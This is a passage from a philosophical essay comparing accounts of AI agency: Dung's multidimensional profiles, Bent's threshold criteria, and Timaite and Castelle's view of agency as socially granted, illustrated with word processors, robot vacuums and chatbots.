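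This uncomfortable result shows that some of the dimensions measure a system's circumstances. Connecting a chatbot to a file system raises its efficacy without changing its representations or motivation. A timer that sends it a prompt every morning would arguably raise its autonomy. It is unclear whether these changes make the chatbot more of an agent or only let it do more, which is close to the original question.

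Under Dung's rule, one system has more agency than another overall only if it does at least as well on every dimension and better on at least one. The Roomba and the chatbot both have more agency than the word processor. But the Roomba does better on efficacy and the chatbot on planning, so neither has more agency than the other overall, and they can be ranked only on particular dimensions.

### A threshold for calling something an agent

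Dung's scheme has a very low entry requirement. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, treats agency as a matter of degree but sets a higher minimum. She worries that researchers can't compare their results if they use the same word for different things. At one AI conference, for example, one paper used "agents" for language models that worked together on medical decisions, and another for systems that learned tasks such as hide and seek.

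Bent requires an agent to have a lasting, measurable effect on its environment, to pursue adaptable goals in several steps, and to keep a record of its environment that persists between interactions. Systems that meet these conditions can reach a threshold, intermediate or advanced level on each of five dimensions. She prefers the term "agenticness" for what these dimensions measure, and sets aside the philosophical concept of agency.

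She places a standard vacuum robot with a stored map at the threshold level for interaction with its environment and for goals. It reaches the intermediate level for autonomy and for "temporal coherence", which means keeping track of things over time. It does worst on learning, because she thinks it cannot improve with experience. The original Roomba would probably not qualify as an agent, since it keeps no map.

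Simple chatbots fall below the threshold because they typically have no meaningful effect on their environment, keep no lasting record and only react. Bent treats language models with tools as edge cases whose status depends on the details. A personal assistant that remembers its user's preferences, arranges travel and makes calls rates higher than the vacuum robot, with intermediate levels on everything except learning.

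Bent does not discuss word processors. A word processor has a measurable and lasting effect, because the documents it changes stay changed, and it can keep its settings and exceptions from one session to the next. But it does not meet the requirement for goals. As with Floridi and Sanders's criteria, lack of motivation is the main reason it does not count as an agent.

Dung and Bent both allow for degrees of agency, but they can still disagree about whether a simple chatbot is an agent. Dung attributes the goal of predicting text to large language models, which would be enough for a minimal kind of agency. For Bent, a chatbot that only answers questions does not pass the entry test. They also classify evidence differently. When a Roomba corrects its map, the map is a record kept over time under Bent's scheme, but the correction could equally count as learning. Chai and Railton's seven capacities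 include expectation, which neither Dung nor Bent treats as a separate dimension.

Treating agency as a matter of degree therefore shifts much of the dispute to which dimensions should count. A decathlon can rank athletes with very different talents, but only because somebody chose the ten events and how to score them. Dung defends his choice of dimensions as useful. He wants an account that applies to systems regardless of their material or origin, stays close to how people already use the word, and is informative about how systems differ.

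This is a reasonable defence, but it doesn't remove the old disagreements. Like Butlin, Dung holds that planning counts towards agency only if the system has learned to plan. A chess program that searches ten moves ahead using rules a programmer wrote would get no credit for planning, which is surprising if agency shouldn't depend on where a system came from. Dung's reason is that learning makes planning flexible. One could reply that we should then measure the flexibility, and give the same credit to a program that had it from the start.

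Profiles are still more informative than a yes or no. They show, for instance, that a chatbot is weak at starting and acting without help, while a robot vacuum cleaner is weak at working out anything new. Systems can also meet the three tests to different degrees, and a profile based on those tests would be easier to relate to a definition because each test has a reason behind it.

### Agency as something people grant

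Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, reject both thresholds and degrees of agency. They argue that agency comes from social interactions in which people treat something as an agent, and is not a property of an individual system. In their view, it can vary with the observer and the situation.

Their view draws on an account of agency from linguistic anthropology that has two parts, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility includes controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something and anticipating how others will react. Accountability means that others may praise or blame an agent, recognise its right to do something, hold it to a duty or ask it to explain itself. Timaite and Castelle examined six definitions of agents from 1990s AI research, including Franklin and Graesser's. Five left out accountability entirely.

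Timaite and Castelle suggest asking some questions about a supposed AI agent. Would we blame it for a failure, and would this do any good if it can't learn from the blame? Can it answer for what it did, when its explanations may have little to do with how it produced its earlier outputs? Would we give it a present and expect one in return? They think that as long as such questions sound absurd, AI "agents" have little real agency.

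By this standard, none of the three does well. People swear at word processors, but they send their complaints to Microsoft. If a robot vacuum cleaner breaks a vase, its owner might blame the manufacturer or whoever left the vase on the floor. Chatbots are a more complicated case. Many users thank them, ask for their reasons and tell them off, and if a chatbot stores memories, a rebuke may change what it does later. But a chatbot that deletes somebody's files cannot compensate them, so people look to a company for compensation.

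Timaite and Castelle also point out that companies can benefit from calling their products agents. If people accept that an AI system acted by itself, they may be less inclined to blame its developers. This is a good reason to be suspicious of the word in advertisements and in court, but the system may still have features that make it an agent.

Medieval courts in Europe sometimes tried pigs for killing children. A trial held the pig to account, but it didn't change why the pig had attacked. To explain the attack, we need to know what the pig perceived and wanted, and these were facts about the pig before the trial. Likewise, a fox can hunt for food even if nobody ever sees it.

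Timaite and Castelle could reply that perceiving and wanting make something an animal with goals, and that "agent" is a social title we give to only some such things. That use of the word is legitimate and close to the older notion of a moral agent, which List already separates from an intentional one. Timaite and Castelle's account also seems to depend on facts about what systems can do, since flexibility is half of the account and people usually have reasons for demanding explanations from a neighbour and not from a doorbell.

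Keeping the two notions apart also answers much of their worry about blame. A law can make a dog's owner pay for a bite even if the dog bit somebody on purpose. Similarly, a court could accept that a chatbot had pursued a goal when it deleted the files and still make the company that sold it pay for the damage.
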